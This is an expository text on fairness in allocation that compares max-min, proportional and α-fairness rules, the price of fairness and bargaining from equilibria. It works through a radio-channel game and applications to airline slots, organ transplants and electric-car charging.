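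Rawls also stated this ordered version, but he doubted that real societies would need it, because he thought that when the better off could gain a lot, there would surely be some way for the worse off to gain too. That assumption can fail in a network, where a connection limited by the first link cannot use the spare capacity on the second.

In the radio game, the first step is enough to select (4, 4), without using the equilibrium. Both players do better than at the equilibrium, (1, 3), but the rule does not guarantee this. If player 2 got 4.5 from a collision instead of 3, both players would still transmit all the time, for payoffs of (1, 4.5). Max-min fairness would still select (4, 4), and player 2 would lose by agreeing to it.

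The rule requires less information than the sum does. Rawls points out that we only have to identify the least favoured person and know what that person prefers, without measuring how much everyone else gains or loses. But the scale can determine who counts as worst off. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, note that players' utilities are often normalised to make them comparable, and their main results assume that every player has the same maximum. If we rescale the radio game so that 12 for player 1 and 6 for player 2 both become 1, max-min fairness gives each player half of their maximum, which is (6, 3) in megabits.

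Equality can mean giving the players the same amount of data, or giving each player the same fraction of the data they would get with the channel to themselves. The second is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution with zero as the disagreement point.

### Large losses for small gains

Harsanyi's main moral objection to the difference principle is that it always puts the worst-off person's interests first, however little is at stake for them. He imagines a very expensive treatment that would slightly improve the condition of one person with a severe intellectual disability. A society could pay for it only by denying higher education to some of its most brilliant members. The principle would require the treatment, no matter how many people lost that education or how much they wanted it.

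The radio game becomes just as lopsided if player 1's radio delivers 1,200 on a clear channel instead of 12. Max-min fairness gives player 1 a smaller share of the slots as its radio improves, so player 1 now gets one slot in every 201, and both players get about 5.97. An equal split of the slots would give them (600, 3). Compared with that split, max-min fairness gives player 2 about 3 more and player 1 about 594 less.

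Rawls raised a similar objection himself, writing that it seems extraordinary for the justice of giving the better off another billion dollars to depend on whether the worst off gain or lose a penny. He answers that such choices do not arise in practice. The difference principle applies to the basic structure of a society that already has equal liberties and fair opportunities, and he expects open competition and wider education to keep inequalities moderate. He adds that social justice is not about dividing amounts of something among given individuals. That may protect the difference principle, but it does not support using max-min fairness to share a radio channel, because sharing a channel is a division of that kind.

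Rawls also appealed to Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and never merely as means. He thought we violate this principle when we pass over the less fortunate because others would benefit more. Harsanyi replied that denying people a resource they don't own is not using them. If it were, giving absolute priority to one person's trivial need would use everyone else in the same way. This reply seems right about absolute priority, but it leaves room for giving the worse off some extra weight.

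Rawls himself described a less egalitarian view as "perhaps more plausible at first sight". On this view, benefits to a person always matter, but they matter less the further ahead that person gets.

### α-fairness

Mo and Walrand turned that idea into an adjustable rule for computer networks. It chooses the outcome that maximises the sum of fα(ui) over all players, where

fα(u) = u^(1 − α)/(1 − α) if α ≠ 1, and fα(u) = log u if α = 1.

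A small gain for someone whose payoff is *u* counts in proportion to 1/u^α. When α = 0, everyone's gains count equally, and the rule maximises the sum. When α = 1, gains count twice as much for a person with half another's payoff, and the rule gives the proportionally fair outcome. When α = 2, that person's gains count four times as much. As α grows, the outcome approaches max-min fairness.

In the radio game, each extra unit for player 2 takes two units from player 1. Moving slots to player 2 therefore improves the outcome until a unit for player 2 counts twice as much as a unit for player 1, which happens when (u1/u2)^α = 2. The best outcome has u1/u2 = 2^(1/α).

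| α | Payoffs | Player 1's share of the slots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (12, 0) | 100% |
| 1/2 | (8, 2) | 67% |
| 1 | (6, 3) | 50% |
| 2 | (4.97, 3.51) | 41% |
| 10 | (4.19, 3.91) | 35% |
| no limit | (4, 4) | 33% |

Player 2 does worse than at the equilibrium for any α below 1. When payoffs are measured from zero, no value of α gives player 2 more than player 1. We have to choose a baseline as well as α, because the outcomes change if we apply the formula to gains over the equilibrium and allow nobody to lose. They then run from (6, 3) at α = 0, through the Nash bargaining solution, (3.5, 4.25), at α = 1, towards the equal-gains point, (2.67, 4.67), as α increases.

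Choosing α does not replace choosing units either. On the scale where each player's maximum is 1, every positive α selects the equal split of the slots. Mo and Walrand similarly observe that connections sharing a single link get equal rates for any positive α. The value of α matters only when some players use more of the resource than others per unit of payoff.

That is the case for the long connection across two links. Mo and Walrand call the fair rate for it "a matter of controversy", because under max-min fairness it gets as much as a short connection while using capacity on both links. They wanted a rule that could strike different balances between fairness to users and efficient use of the network, and that users' computers could apply without help from the routers in between. In one simulation of five connections sharing a bottleneck, the fastest got about 3.1 times as much data through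 as the slowest under a standard internet protocol, and about 1.3 times as much under their α = 1 method.

α-fairness measures inequality by ratios, so doubling everyone's payoffs does not change how it ranks outcomes. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) compares a family of this kind with the Kolm family, which is concerned with differences. Adding the same amount to everyone's payoff does not change a Kolm ranking. The choice between them resembles the choice between the proportional and equal-gains lines.

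### The generalised Gini function

Another adjustable rule gives people weights according to their rank. We list the payoffs from smallest to largest, u(1) ≤ u(2) ≤ … ≤ u(n), and maximise

w1·u(1) + w2·u(2) + … + wn·u(n),

where the weights add up to 1 and never increase from one rank to the next. This is the generalised Gini function. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, present it alongside α-fairness as a way of moving between the sum and the minimum. Equal weights give the same ranking as the sum, and putting all the weight on the first rank gives the minimum.

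In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) require the weights to be positive and strictly decreasing. The function then rises when somebody gains and nobody loses, and its value does not depend on who gets which payoff. It also satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which moving a unit from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if none of it is lost and the gap between them narrows.

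In the radio game the transfers are wasteful, because player 1 gives up two units for each one that player 2 gains. Let *w* be the weight on the worse-off player. Between (12, 0) and (4, 4) that is player 2, and the function equals

w·u2 + (1 − w)(12 − 2·u2) = 12(1 − w) + (3w − 2)·u2.

If *w* is above 2/3, the function rises with u2 until (4, 4). Beyond that point, player 1 becomes the worse-off player and the function falls. If *w* is below 2/3, the function is largest at (12, 0). At exactly 2/3, every point between (12, 0) and (4, 4) is equally good. Raising *w* from 0.66 to 0.67 therefore cuts player 1's payoff from 12 to 4.

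Fixed weights on named players produce a similar jump, but all the way from (12, 0) to (0, 6). Gini weights depend on rank, so the extra weight moves to player 1 as soon as player 1 falls behind, and the jump stops at equal payoffs.

The jump happens because the Gini function has the same rate of exchange at every level of inequality. Under it, the better-off player should give up at most w/(1 − w) units for each unit the worse-off player gains, whether the payoffs are (11, 0.5) or (5, 3.5). Under α-fairness the acceptable rate is (u1/u2)^α, which falls as the gap closes, so the players stop somewhere in between. A falling rate seems closer to how most people think about inequality, but α-fairness can lead to extreme rates. At payoffs of (100, 1) and with α = 2, a unit for the poorer player is worth 10,000 units for the richer one. Someone who found α = 2 reasonable for the payoffs in the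 table might well reject it here.

*Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2025) instead uses α for the fraction of people whose outcomes count. If α is 0.1, its rule maximises the average outcome of the worst-off tenth of the population. The rule is easy to explain to the public, but it violates the Pigou–Dalton principle, because a transfer between two people who both stay within the worst-off tenth doesn't change the average.

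### Who chooses the parameter?

Bertsimas and colleagues call α the inequality aversion parameter and leave it to a central decision maker. In one of their examples, the US Federal Aviation Administration has to reallocate landing slots among airlines in bad weather, and minimising the total cost of delays could be very hard on one airline. They recommend treating α as a long-term decision for all cases, because competing airlines are unlikely to accept a balance that changes from one case to the next. Fixing α in advance makes it harder to tailor the rule to a particular dispute, but an airline that can predict that its delays will usually be the cheapest will still want a high α.

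Another option is to ask the public. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) estimates α by asking people how valuable it is to society to give extra utility to someone at each of seven levels of utility. α is 1 if people say a gain is worth twice as much to society when it goes to someone with half the utility, and 2 if they say it is worth four times as much. This would give a decision maker some democratic support, but it measures what people believe about fairness, and a minority that loses under the popular value of α can still dispute the majority's view.

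*When to Ask a Question* (2026), a paper on when generative AI tools should ask their users for clarification, defends such a parameter on the grounds that it can match "different ethical or policy priorities". That flexibility is useful, but it gives no reason to prefer one priority over another. Kumar and Yeoh's method has a further parameter, β. It maximises (1 − β) times the total plus β times a separate measure of fairness, and someone has to choose both the measure and β. If the measure is the smaller payoff, the best outcome in the radio game jumps from (12, 0) to (4, 4) when β passes 1/2.

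Different moral views can lead to the same outcome. Mo and Walrand also allow each player's term in the sum to have its own weight. With α = 1 and double weight for player 2, the radio game's best outcome is (4, 4), the same as under max-min fairness. One person might support the double weight because player 2 is worse off, and another because player 2 has paid for a better service. They would disagree if player 2 became the better-off player.

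Goel, Meyerson and Weber (2009), in *Fair welfare maximization*, accept that choosing a welfare function amounts to choosing the outcome, and they try not to depend on any single function. They assess each outcome using every welfare function that treats people alike, rises with each person's payoff, never increases when the same total is shared less equally, and meets a few technical conditions. For each function, they divide the outcome's welfare by the highest welfare any outcome could achieve. The lowest of these fractions is the outcome's fairness ratio.

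In the radio game, the outcome (6, 3) achieves at least 75% of the largest possible value on every function. The sum and the minimum are the most demanding cases, and it achieves exactly 75% on both, with a total of 9 out of a possible 12 and a minimum of 3 out of a possible 4. Giving player 2 more would lower the percentage for the sum, and giving player 2 less would lower the percentage for the minimum. People who disagree about α therefore have a good reason to settle on (6, 3), provided that they agree to measure payoffs in megabits from zero. But player 2 already gets 3 at the equilibrium, and so has no reason to accept zero as the baseline.

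## How much total payoff does fairness cost?

Splitting the slots equally instead of giving them all to player 1 raises player 2's payoff from 0 to 3 and lowers player 1's from 12 to 6. The total falls from 12 to 9, a loss of 25%. In 2011, Bertsimas and colleagues named this percentage the price of fairness. If *S* is the largest possible total and *F* is the total at the fair outcome, then

price of fairness = (S − F)/S.

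We can calculate it for any rule that selects an outcome. In the radio game it ranges from 25% to 43%.

| Rule | Payoffs | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional fairness, measured from zero | (6, 3) | 9 | 25% |
| Max-min fairness | (4, 4) | 8 | 33% |
| Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky | (3.5, 4.25) | 7.75 | 35% |
| Equal gains over the equilibrium | (2.67, 4.67) | 7.33 | 39% |
| Same proportions as the equilibrium | (1.71, 5.14) | 6.86 | 43% |

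All of these totals are well above the equilibrium total of 4. The fair outcomes seem to give up a lot only when compared with (12, 0), which player 2 would refuse. If neither player may do worse than at the equilibrium, the largest possible total is 9. The Nash solution is 14% below that total, compared with 35% below 12. Of the 4.25 units by which it falls short of 12, 3 are lost in getting player 2 to agree at all, and only 1.25 in dividing the gain more evenly.

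### The worst case with equal maximum payoffs

Bertsimas and colleagues also worked out how high the price can go. Suppose that payoffs start from zero, that the payoff set is convex, and that each of the *n* players would get the same maximum payoff if the others made way. Under proportional fairness, which maximises the product of the payoffs, the price is at most

1 − (2√n − 1)/n.

Under max-min fairness, which puts the lowest payoff first, it is at most

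1 − 4n/(n + 1)².

| Players | Proportional fairness | Max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 9 | 44% | 64% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

These figures are maximum losses, and the loss will be smaller in most games. Both maximums approach 100% as the number of players grows. The guaranteed share of the maximum total payoff shrinks roughly as 2/√n under proportional fairness and faster, roughly as 4/n, under max-min fairness. With 100 players, proportional fairness guarantees 19% of the maximum total and max-min fairness guarantees 4%.

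Even an ordinary game can reach the maximum loss, or come close to it. In the earlier network, where one long connection and two short ones share two links of capacity 12, the largest total is 24. Proportional fairness gives rates of 4, 8 and 8, which add up to 20. This is a loss of 16.7%, close to the 17.9% maximum that the formula gives for three players. Max-min fairness gives 6 to each, a loss of 25%, which equals the maximum for three players.

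Larger networks of the same kind behave similarly. Suppose three links each carry one short connection, and six long connections each cross all three links. The total is largest when the long connections get nothing. Proportional fairness gives each long connection a ninth of a link's capacity and each short one a third. The total is then 44% below its maximum, which is the largest loss possible under proportional fairness with nine players.

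### Why the loss has a limit

The proof for proportional fairness takes only a few lines. Choose units in which every player's maximum is 1. Let *x* be the proportionally fair outcome, with total *F*, and let *y* be the outcome with the largest total, *S*. By the percentage test for proportional fairness, the percentage changes from *x* to any other outcome add up to zero or less. For *y*, this means that

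y1/x1 + … + yn/xn ≤ n.

Geometrically, a straight line (or a plane, with more players) touches the payoff set at *x*, and no possible outcome lies beyond it. This has two consequences.

1. Nobody's fair payoff is very low. Some outcome gives player *i* a payoff of 1, and the same test applied to that outcome gives 1/xi ≤ n. Every player therefore gets at least 1/n of their maximum.
2. The players who do well at *y* can't all do badly at *x*. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, S² is at most (y1/x1 + … + yn/xn) times (x1·y1 + … + xn·yn). The first bracket is at most *n*, so the second is at least S²/n.

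Now split each fair payoff xi into xi·yi and xi(1 − yi). Added up over all the players, the first parts come to at least S²/n. Since each xi is at least 1/n, the second parts come to at least (n − S)/n. Adding the two and dividing by *S* gives

F/S ≥ (S + n/S − 1)/n.

The right-hand side is smallest when S = √n, where it equals (2√n − 1)/n.

The fair outcome therefore does worst when the largest total comes from giving about √n players their maximum and the others nothing. If fewer players get their maximum, *S* is small, so the fair outcome can lose less. If more do, the line through *x* allows this only if the fair outcome already gives those players high payoffs.

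The bound for max-min fairness has a similar proof. If the lowest payoff is *t*, some line c1·u1 + … + cn·un = 1 touches the payoff set at the point where everyone gets *t*, with every *c* between 0 and 1. The *c*'s therefore add up to 1/t. Their sum is at most 1 + (n − S), because c1·y1 + … + cn·yn is at most 1 and the remainder, c1(1 − y1) + … + cn(1 − yn), is at most n − S. So *t* is at least 1/(n + 1 − S). The fair total *F* is at least *nt*, so F/S is at least n/(S(n + 1 − S)). This bound is smallest when S = (n + 1)/2.

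The ceiling of 8.6% for two players is slightly too high. The later manuscript *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* attributes the gap to players who get only part of their maximum at *y*. The ceiling could be reached only if such a player's fair payoff were both 1/√n, to make the Cauchy–Schwarz step exact, and 1/n, to make the other step exact. With two players, *S* would have to be √2, or about 1.41, so one player would get 1 and the other about 0.41. The second player cannot meet both conditions.

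The correct limit for two players is (2 − √3)/4, or 6.7%. A game reaches it when the frontier is the line 0.73·u1 + u2 = 1, with neither payoff above 1. The total is then largest at about (1, 0.27), and the fair outcome is about (0.68, 0.5). The correction doesn't change the limit when *n* is a perfect square, so the figures for 4, 9 and 100 players are still right.

### Unequal maximum payoffs

The radio game loses 25%, far more than 6.7%, because its players have different maximum payoffs. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* shows that such differences increase the largest possible loss, up to a limit of 1 − 1/n for both rules. The loss approaches that limit when one player's maximum is much larger than everyone else's. In this result, max-min fairness compares players' payoffs as fractions of their own maximums, so it selects (6, 3) in the radio game instead of (4, 4).

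The loss is limited because both rules guarantee each player at least 1/n of their maximum payoff, so the fair total is at least 1/n of the sum of these maxima. The largest total cannot exceed that sum, so with two players, either kind of fairness reduces the total by at most half.

When players can only take turns with a resource, proportional fairness gives everyone an equal share of the time. The total is then the average of what the players would get alone, while the largest possible total is the highest of those amounts. The price of fairness is therefore

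1 − average/highest.

In the radio game, fairness reduces the total payoff from 12 to 9, a loss of 25%. For the three radios with clear-channel payoffs of 12, 6 and 1, the loss is 47%. The manuscript's formulas also give exactly 25% for two players with maxima of 12 and 6, under both rules. The radio game is therefore a worst case, and neither rule would lose a larger share of the maximum total payoff on any other convex payoff set with those maxima.

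Equalising the payoffs rather than the slots can lose almost all of the largest total. If player 1's clear-channel payoff were 1,200, giving both players 5.97 would lose 99% of that total, whereas an equal split of the slots would lose just under half.

Fairness reduces the total payoff by less when returns diminish. In the earlier version of the radio game where the most urgent data goes first, the largest total is 13.4. An equal split of the slots gives 12.7, so proportional fairness reduces the total by 5% instead of 25%. Equal payoffs reduce it by 20% instead of 33%. The reductions are smaller because player 1 gives up the slots worth least to it.

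### When the percentage means something

If we keep the same radios and schedule but rescale the payoffs so that each player's maximum is 1, every point on the frontier has the same total, and the price of fairness falls from 25% to zero. The 25% came entirely from counting a megabit as equally valuable whoever receives it.

If the payoffs are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, both scales represent the players' preferences equally well. The same agreement then shows a loss of 25% on one scale and no loss on the other, so neither figure measures how much total payoff is lost to fairness. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* therefore treats equal maxima as a harmless convention in such cases, since we can always choose scales that make them equal.

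The convention loses important information when the units have a meaning of their own. The manuscript's examples are money, minutes of flight delay and quality-adjusted life-years, which weight each year of life by the patient's health. If a kidney would give one patient twelve more such years and another patient six, rescaling both gains to 1 would hide the difference that a hospital most needs to know about. In such cases, the higher ceilings for unequal maxima apply.

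So the figure of 6.7% for two players is reassuring only if their maximum payoffs are equal, measured in a unit worth adding up. This is true of connections that share a network and could each fill the same link, but the maximum payoffs of two patients or two airlines will often differ.

### Without lotteries or turns

Convexity matters even more than equal maxima. Suppose one dose of a drug would give either of two patients ten more years of life, while splitting it equally would give each only one month. In months, the possible outcomes are (120, 0), (0, 120) and (1, 1). The product of the payoffs is zero for the first two, so proportional fairness selects (1, 1), as does max-min fairness.

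The total falls from 120 to 2, a loss of more than 98%, even though there are only two players and their maxima are equal. If half a dose were less useful still, the loss would be even closer to 100%. The proof above fails here because it relies on a straight line that touches the payoff set at the fair outcome and has no outcomes beyond it. No such line exists at (1, 1), since any downward-sloping line through that point has at least one of the other two outcomes beyond it.

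Tossing a coin for the whole dose restores convexity, as Bertsimas and colleagues note of randomisation in general. Each patient then gets five years on average, the expected total is still ten years, and the price of fairness falls to zero. This is a full solution only if a fair chance is enough. People who care about how equal the patients are afterwards will object that one of them still gets nothing, just as they would object to Harsanyi's treatment of coin flips. Radio users can avoid this problem by taking turns, but the patients can't because there is only one dose.

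### The price of each α

In their later paper, Bertsimas and colleagues extend the ceilings to every value of α, again for equal maxima. The price of α-fairness is at most one minus the smallest value that

(x^(1 + 1/α) + n − x) / (x^(1 + 1/α) + (n − x)x)

takes for *x* between 1 and *n*. Setting α = 1 gives the ceiling for proportional fairness, and letting α grow without limit gives the one for max-min fairness.

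They also define the price of efficiency as the percentage by which the lowest payoff falls short of what max-min fairness would guarantee. For example, suppose that four players share 4 units of a resource and each player's payoff is capped at 1. Three of them need 1 unit of the resource per unit of payoff, and the fourth needs 4. Proportional fairness gives payoffs of (1, 1, 1, 0.25), which also maximises the total. Max-min fairness gives everyone 0.57. The fourth player's 0.25 is 56% lower than that, so the price of efficiency is 56%.

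Their formulas give these ceilings for four players:

| α | Price of fairness | Price of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 18% | 83% |
| 1 | 25% | 56% |
| 2 | 30% | 32% |
| no limit | 36% | 0% |

Bertsimas and colleagues suggest that a manager who wants to balance the two prices could choose α = 2. They also argue that a manager dealing with four parties should maximise the sum, use max-min fairness, or choose an α between about 1/2 and 2. Above 2, switching to max-min fairness reduces the total only slightly further, and below 1/2 the worst-off player has so little protection that the manager might as well maximise the sum.

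Balancing the prices is a practical way to choose α, but it makes the moral assumption that losing 30% of the total payoff is about as bad as taking 30% from the worst-off player. A utilitarian would care only about the total, and a strict follower of max-min fairness only about the worst-off player.

### Delays shared among airlines

Bertsimas and colleagues tested their ceilings on the allocation of landing slots in bad weather. The Federal Aviation Administration allocates these slots in the order of the original timetable, a rule called ration by schedule. Researchers had proposed schedules that would cut the total delay by close to 10%, but nobody had used them. Bertsimas and colleagues attribute this partly to doubts about whether the airlines would share the improvement fairly.

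In their model, an airline's payoff is the number of minutes of delay it saves compared with ration by schedule. The existing rule therefore serves as the disagreement point, and proportional fairness gives the Nash bargaining solution. They ran the model on historical data for four airlines, 54 airports and about 4,000 flights a day. For 13 May 2005, a day of severe weather, the savings in minutes were:

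| Rule | Airline 1 | Airline 2 | Airline 3 | Airline 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0 | 990 | 990 | 2,250 | 4,230 |
| Proportional fairness | 892.5 | 922.5 | 922.5 | 1,215 | 3,952.5 |
| Max-min fairness | 967.5 | 967.5 | 967.5 | 967.5 | 3,870 |

Proportional fairness reduced the total saving by 6.6% from its maximum, and max-min fairness reduced it by 8.5%. On the other day reported, 27 July 2006, the reductions were 5.2% and 5.6%. All of these losses were far below the largest possible for four players, which are 25% under proportional fairness and 36% under max-min fairness.

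In return for those losses, the airlines shared the savings much more evenly. Maximising the total left one airline with no saving in May and two with none in July. Under the existing rule, the airlines had 46,821 minutes of delay between them in May. Maximising the total saving would have cut that delay by 9.0%, and equal savings for every airline would have cut it by 8.3%, a difference of 360 minutes.

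The results for the same two days are quite different when payoffs are measured in minutes of passengers' time, so that a delay to a full aircraft counts for more than an equal delay to a half-empty one.

| Unit of delay | Day | Proportional fairness | Max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight minutes | May 2005 | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Flight minutes | July 2006 | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| Passenger minutes | May 2005 | 22.7% | 30.9% |
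| Passenger minutes | July 2006 | 21.3% | 26.8% |

Airlines 3 and 4 carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the other two, so they could save more passenger time with the same slots. Maximising the total gave them all the savings on both days. When the maxima differ by a factor of 1.6, the formulas of Bertsimas and colleagues give upper limits of 37% and 53% on the losses. The actual losses were more than half of these limits.

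Both units measure something real, so we can't dismiss the higher prices of fairness as we could if the payoffs were arbitrary utilities. The regulator has to decide whether it is sharing out delays among airlines or among travellers. If travellers matter most, airlines may not be the right parties to treat equally. The evidence is also thin, because it covers only two days in a model that plans the whole day at once.

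### Kidneys and hearts

The price of fairness can also measure how much total payoff is lost by giving priority to a group. In a kidney exchange, patients who have willing but incompatible donors swap those donors with each other. Highly sensitised patients would reject most donors' kidneys, so they are hard to include in a swap, and an exchange that maximises the number of transplants may pass them over. *Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange* (Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm, 2014) studies how many transplants are lost when an exchange first matches as many of these patients as possible and only then maximises the total.

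Fairness to patients who are hard to match can reduce the total number of transplants. Suppose a patient with blood type AB has a type O donor, whose kidney every blood type can accept. A three-way swap gives the most transplants. The O kidney goes to an O patient, whose type A donor gives to an A patient, whose AB donor gives to the original AB patient. But the O kidney may be the only chance of a transplant for a highly sensitised O patient whose own donor is AB. If that patient gets it, their donor can give to the AB patient, and the swap ends after two transplants instead of three.

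Few people have type AB blood, so such conflicts should be rare. Dickerson and colleagues prove that in a very large random pool, the priority rule reduces the number of transplants by at most 2/33, or about 6%. With the mix of blood types in the US population, the limit is about 1.5%.

But when they applied fair rules to real data from the United Network for Organ Sharing's national exchange, the price of fairness was often far from zero. The proof's low upper bound is useful only when the real pool resembles the one it assumes, which is enormous and in which more than 60% of patients are relatively easy to match. In the real exchange, about 60% of patients were highly sensitised, which made them hard to match.

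Allocating donor hearts involves a similar conflict over urgency. Giving a heart to the sickest patient prevents a death on the waiting list, but a healthier patient might live longer with it. In simulations of the US system, favouring the sickest reduces total quality-adjusted life-years by 7.7% compared with a rule that maximises them. The loss rises to 11% if hospitals share hearts over a wider area, limited by the roughly four hours a heart can survive outside the body.

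Hasankhani (2020), in *Analysis of Allocation Rules for Heart Transplantation*, found that the rule with the best overall results moves priority from sicker and older patients to healthier and younger ones. Proportional fairness achieved total utility about midway between this rule and max-min fairness. Hasankhani and Khademi (2022), in *Proportionally fair organ transplantation allocation rules*, recommend proportional fairness for organs in general because existing fairness measures waste many life-years. They interpret it as the Nash bargain that patients would reach if each wanted as many quality-adjusted life-years as possible.

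Proportional fairness gives up less total payoff, which is a good reason to choose it if one already thinks both rules are fair enough. This would not persuade someone who believes the most urgent patient has the strongest claim, because on that view the extra life-years go to the wrong people.

Some improvements in fairness don't reduce total payoff, because existing rules can be inefficient as well as unfair. Hasankhani simulated a small change to the US heart transplant rules that merged the three nearest geographical zones, so that patients a little further from the donor no longer had to wait behind everyone closer. Between 2006 and 2014, the change would have prevented an average of 319 deaths out of 3,738 and come closer than the existing rules to the fairest possible allocation.

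## Is the equilibrium a legitimate starting point?

Both fairness lines and both bargaining solutions measure the players' gains relative to the equilibrium, (1, 3). Anyone who thinks the equilibrium has no moral weight can therefore reject the outcomes these rules select, even if the rules divide the gains fairly.

The main argument for starting from the equilibrium is that a player has good reason to refuse an agreement that gives it less than it would get without one. In the radio game, player 2 gets 3 if the talks fail, so accepting 2 would be foolish. The argument is unusually strong in this game because each player can secure its equilibrium payoff alone. By always transmitting, player 1 gets at least 1 and player 2 gets at least 3, whatever the other does.

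An equilibrium also doesn't depend on comparisons between players, so it involves no judgement about whose payoffs matter more. Kameda and colleagues go further and call it fair because it results from free competition, but the argument from refusal doesn't depend on that claim.

With three or more players, though, a player may not get its equilibrium payoff if the whole group fails to agree, because the others can still make a deal among themselves. Treutlein gives an example with equilibrium payoffs of (5, 5, 15), where players 1 and 2 each pursue a private goal and player 3 happens to benefit. If players 1 and 2 instead pursue a goal they share, they get 8 each and player 3 gets only 5. All three could agree on (6, 6, 17), which is better for everyone than the equilibrium, but players 1 and 2 would rather have 8 each. Player 3 can't insist on 15, because it would get only 5 if the three-way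 talks failed.

### When the equilibrium is itself unfair

Suppose a factory pollutes a river and ruins a fishery downstream. If no law stops the factory, pollution is part of the equilibrium, and in a bargain that starts there, the fishery may end up paying the factory to stop. Even if they split the gain equally, the fishery can object that it shouldn't have to pay at all.

One reply is that the fishery's complaint is really about the law. If the fishery had a right to clean water, the game would have a different equilibrium, and the bargain would start there. This is true, but it means an equilibrium is only as fair as the rules and endowments that produce it.

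Some engineers go further and call one type of equilibrium fair because everybody faces the same price for a scarce resource. *The Limits of Fairness of the Variational Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Hall, Dörfler and colleagues, 2025) examines this claim using a game about charging electric cars.

The cars share a limited supply of electricity. Each driver's cost is a penalty that grows with the square of the car's shortfall from its desired charge, plus a bill whose unit price rises with total demand. A generalised Nash equilibrium is a set of charging amounts at which no driver can lower their cost by changing only their own amount, given the supply that the others leave.

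Take two cars that each need one unit of charge when only one unit is available in total. If car *i* takes ui, let its cost be

(1 − ui)² + 0.2·ui·(u1 + u2).

An equal split is an equilibrium, because neither driver wants less charge and neither can take more. So is every other split from about (0.18, 0.82) to (0.82, 0.18). At (0.7, 0.3), for example, driver 2 would like more charge, but driver 1 has taken the rest. Outside this range, the driver with more charge would rather take less and save on the bill.

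A driver's shadow price is the rate at which their cost would fall if they had slightly more of the resource. Here it is 1.8 − 2.2·ui, which gives 0.26 and 1.14 at (0.7, 0.3), and 0.7 for both drivers at the equal split. The equilibrium with equal shadow prices is called variational, and researchers have defended it as fair in work on traffic routing, energy and self-driving cars.

Hall and colleagues object that comparing shadow prices makes sense only if the drivers' costs have a common unit. In a follow-up, *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* (2026), Hall, Nax and Bolognani multiply driver 1's cost by three. This changes neither driver's preferences, so every equilibrium remains an equilibrium. But the variational equilibrium moves from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.66, 0.34), where both shadow prices are 1.05 on the new scale.

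That may be right if driver 1 really needs the charge three times as badly. If driver 1 is only exaggerating, driver 2 has lost almost a third of their charge for no good reason. The scale could also reflect how far each car travels on a unit of electricity, and Hall and colleagues question whether less efficient cars should get more charge.

Equal shadow prices are closely related to maximising the sum. If each driver's cost depended only on their own charge, the variational equilibrium would have the lowest total cost. The objections to maximising the sum therefore also apply to the claim that this equilibrium is fair.

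Hall and colleagues propose choosing a measure of fairness first and then finding the equilibrium that does best by it. The results for the two cars show how much the choice of measure matters:

| How to choose the equilibrium | Driver 1's charge | Driver 1's charge after tripling its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shadow prices | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Lowest total cost | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Lowest cost for the worse-off driver | 0.50 | 0.76 |
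| Nash bargaining solution, with no charging as the disagreement point | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The Nash solution removes any reason to exaggerate the scale of one's costs, but it would also give no extra weight to a driver whose need really was three times as great. Hall and colleagues don't recommend it for every case, and argue that the choice of measure should depend on which information about costs is meaningful and trustworthy.

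This criticism applies to how engineers choose among equilibria. It does not undermine (1, 3), which is the radio game's only equilibrium and remains so however we rescale the payoffs.

Another response to an unfair equilibrium is to change the rules so that the players reach a fairer one. Ekpo, Argawal and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Nash Equilibrium-Seeking Fairness in Multiagent Healthcare Automation*, tried this with three simulated health workers who learn to resuscitate a patient. The researchers measured how evenly the agents shared the work with Jain's index,

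(w1 + … + wn)² / (n(w1² + … + wn²)),

where wi is agent *i*'s workload. The index is 1 if everyone does the same amount and 1/n if one agent does everything.

Without a fairness rule, the index was 0.33, the lowest possible value for three agents, so one agent was doing all the work. Fixed penalties for inequality did not change this. Ekpo and colleagues then required an index of at least 0.85 and let the penalty rise automatically whenever the index was below that. The index reached 0.89, and the team completed the task in 86% of attempts, compared with 83% without a fairness rule and 96% with the largest fixed penalty.

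The method was less reliable with looser requirements. When the required index was 0.75 and 0.65, the actual index averaged only 0.44 and 0.52 respectively. All the agents also had the same payoff, so none could lose by sharing the work. The experiment suggests that a designer can build fairness into an equilibrium, but it doesn't show whether competitors would accept the new rules.

### When there are several equilibria

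The radio game has a single equilibrium only because some data survives a collision. Suppose instead that a collision destroys both signals and costs each player 1 in wasted energy. The game then has three equilibria, which lead to very different bargains:

| Equilibrium | Payoffs | Nash bargaining solution from there |
|---|---|---|
| Only player 1 transmits | (12, 0) | (12, 0) |
| Only player 2 transmits | (0, 6) | (0, 6) |
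| Player 1 transmits with probability 6/7 and player 2 with probability 12/13 | (0, 0) | (6, 3) |

The first two equilibria are already on the frontier, so there is no gain to divide, and every rule that protects the players' equilibrium payoffs leaves those payoffs unchanged. Starting from the equilibrium was meant to protect player 2 from (12, 0), but here it can lead to that outcome.

The charging game has the same problem in an extreme form. Nearly all of its equilibria are on the frontier, because the drivers use the whole supply and one can usually gain only at the other's expense. The choice of equilibrium therefore almost entirely determines how fair the outcome is. Hall and colleagues note that most algorithms find some equilibrium, and that their starting values affect which one. A driver who gets less charge because of those starting values could reasonably object.

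A possible solution is to let the players coordinate even when they fail to agree. In the pseudonymous post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor (2022) suggests using a correlated equilibrium as the fallback. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal assigns each player an action, and no player gains by deviating if the others follow theirs. For example, a coin toss in each slot could decide which radio transmits. Neither radio would gain by breaking the rule, since transmitting out of turn causes a collision. Their average payoffs would be (6, 3).

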